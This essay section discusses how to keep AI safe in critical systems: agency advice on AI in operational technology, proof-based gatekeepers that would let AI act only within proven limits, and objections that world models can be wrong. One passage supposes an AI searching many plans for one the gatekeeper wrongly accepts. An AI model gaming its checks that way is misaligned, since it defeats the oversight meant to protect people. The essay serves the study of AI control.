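In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and waterworks. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

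The agencies are more open to other uses. They note that some modern controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. Where AI influences a process, they recommend setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. They also recommend limiting AI's active control unless a person can intervene, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

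Another recommendation, which depends less on anyone noticing a problem, is for the operator to send data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access to that network. If the AI receives only copies of the readings and has no route back into the network, it cannot switch off a safety function, but it can still give bad advice that an operator may follow.

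All of this advice is voluntary. It shows what security agencies currently consider prudent, but it doesn't measure how often AI makes wrong safety decisions or how well the recommended fallbacks work.

### A gatekeeper for general AI

These documents deal mainly with equipment whose dangers engineers can list. Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems that could carry out almost any task. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

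Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that provably meet human specifications. They reason that testing can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, but a valid proof applies to any system, because even a superintelligent one can't do what is mathematically impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people can let an AI they don't trust search for a proof and then check it with a small program they do trust.

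*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or can set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

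Train protection has the same three parts on a small scale. The world model is the equation for braking distance, the specification is that the train must not pass a certain point, and the proof takes a few lines. For general AI, all three would be much larger. Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. The programme aimed to use advanced AI to help build a gatekeeper of this kind, which would let other AI systems act only within proven limits, in areas such as energy networks.

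Most of the checks on AI agents described earlier forbid listed actions, such as a payment to an unknown account. Under this proposal, a gatekeeper would have the more demanding task of using a world model to predict an action's effects, so it could in principle stop a harmful combination of actions that no rule mentions.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that proofs can be valid but argues that they are about symbols, so they guarantee something about the physical world only to the extent that the model used in the proof matches it. The threats that worry people most, he says, involve human bodies, societies and other systems that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would need accurate data about the current state of the world. Machines also wear out and people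 tamper with them, so relying on a proof about a machine requires continuing to inspect it.

Railway experience supports the first and last of these points. At Talerddig, a train's wheels slid and it did not stop where the braking calculation required, though the mathematics was not at fault. But railway experience also supports the gatekeeper's supporters, because it shows that a useful model need not be exact. ATC-NS assumes the worst possible position for the train ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise allow the world model to include uncertainty and to cover only the setting in which the AI will work.

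This kind of caution becomes more restrictive as the range of possibilities grows. Assuming the worst position for the train ahead wastes at most about a kilometre of track. But a model that allowed for every way people might react to a published article would have to include some very bad reactions, so the gatekeeper would permit almost no articles.

Supporters can also choose a narrower specification. Suppose an AI operates a laboratory's DNA-making machine, and the laboratory wants a gatekeeper to ensure that the machine never makes anything that could start an epidemic. Proving this would require a model of how unfamiliar DNA behaves in human cells and how people spread disease. A program can much more easily check that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The laboratory then can't make new sequences until people approve them, and its safety depends on their judgement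 as well as on the program.

Dickson's objection therefore seems strong against a guarantee that a general AI system will never cause serious harm, but much weaker against a guarantee about one machine with a short specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's own premises don't resolve the objection, because even if an AI cannot do what is mathematically impossible, it may well do something that is impossible only in the model.

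### When proofs become cheap

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro forecast that AI would find the necessary proofs. AI can now write very large proofs that a computer checks, including the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026. People no longer have to write every proof by hand, which removes a serious practical objection to the gatekeeper.

It does much less to answer Dickson. Let *ε* be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and let *μ* be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

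P(harm) ≤ *ε* + *μ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *μ* is 1%, the total risk is at most about 1%. A better proof that reduces *ε* to one in a billion leaves this limit at about 1%, because nearly all of it comes from the model.

The value of *μ* also depends on the AI. A person driving normally may never reach a situation in which a model is wrong. An AI that searches millions of plans for one the gatekeeper will accept is more likely to find such a situation, particularly if the mistake makes a profitable plan look safe. An estimate of *μ* based on ordinary operation could then be far too low.

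Proofs that take little effort can still improve the model indirectly. A failed proof often exposes a missing assumption, as Platzer and Quesel found with the European train control specification. If proofs are easy to attempt, engineers can try them on every draft of a specification. They can also use more detailed models and prove more of the protection layer's own software correct, which CENELEC already highly recommends at levels 3 and 4.

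Zheng and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could also help to write the specification by extracting requirements from documents and looking for missing assumptions. People and conventional tools would keep control of the result, checking each draft for contradictions, tracing it back to the system's requirements and comparing it with observed behaviour. Zheng and colleagues still list writing specifications and keeping models faithful to reality as open research problems.

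ISO/IEC illustrates the difficulty with a car that must detect every pedestrian. Someone has to define what counts as a pedestrian, including whether a person in a wheelchair does. If the requirements and the recorded data both left out people in wheelchairs, a specification that also left them out could pass all these checks. A computer could then correctly verify a proof that the car stops for every pedestrian, even though the car might not stop for a person in a wheelchair.
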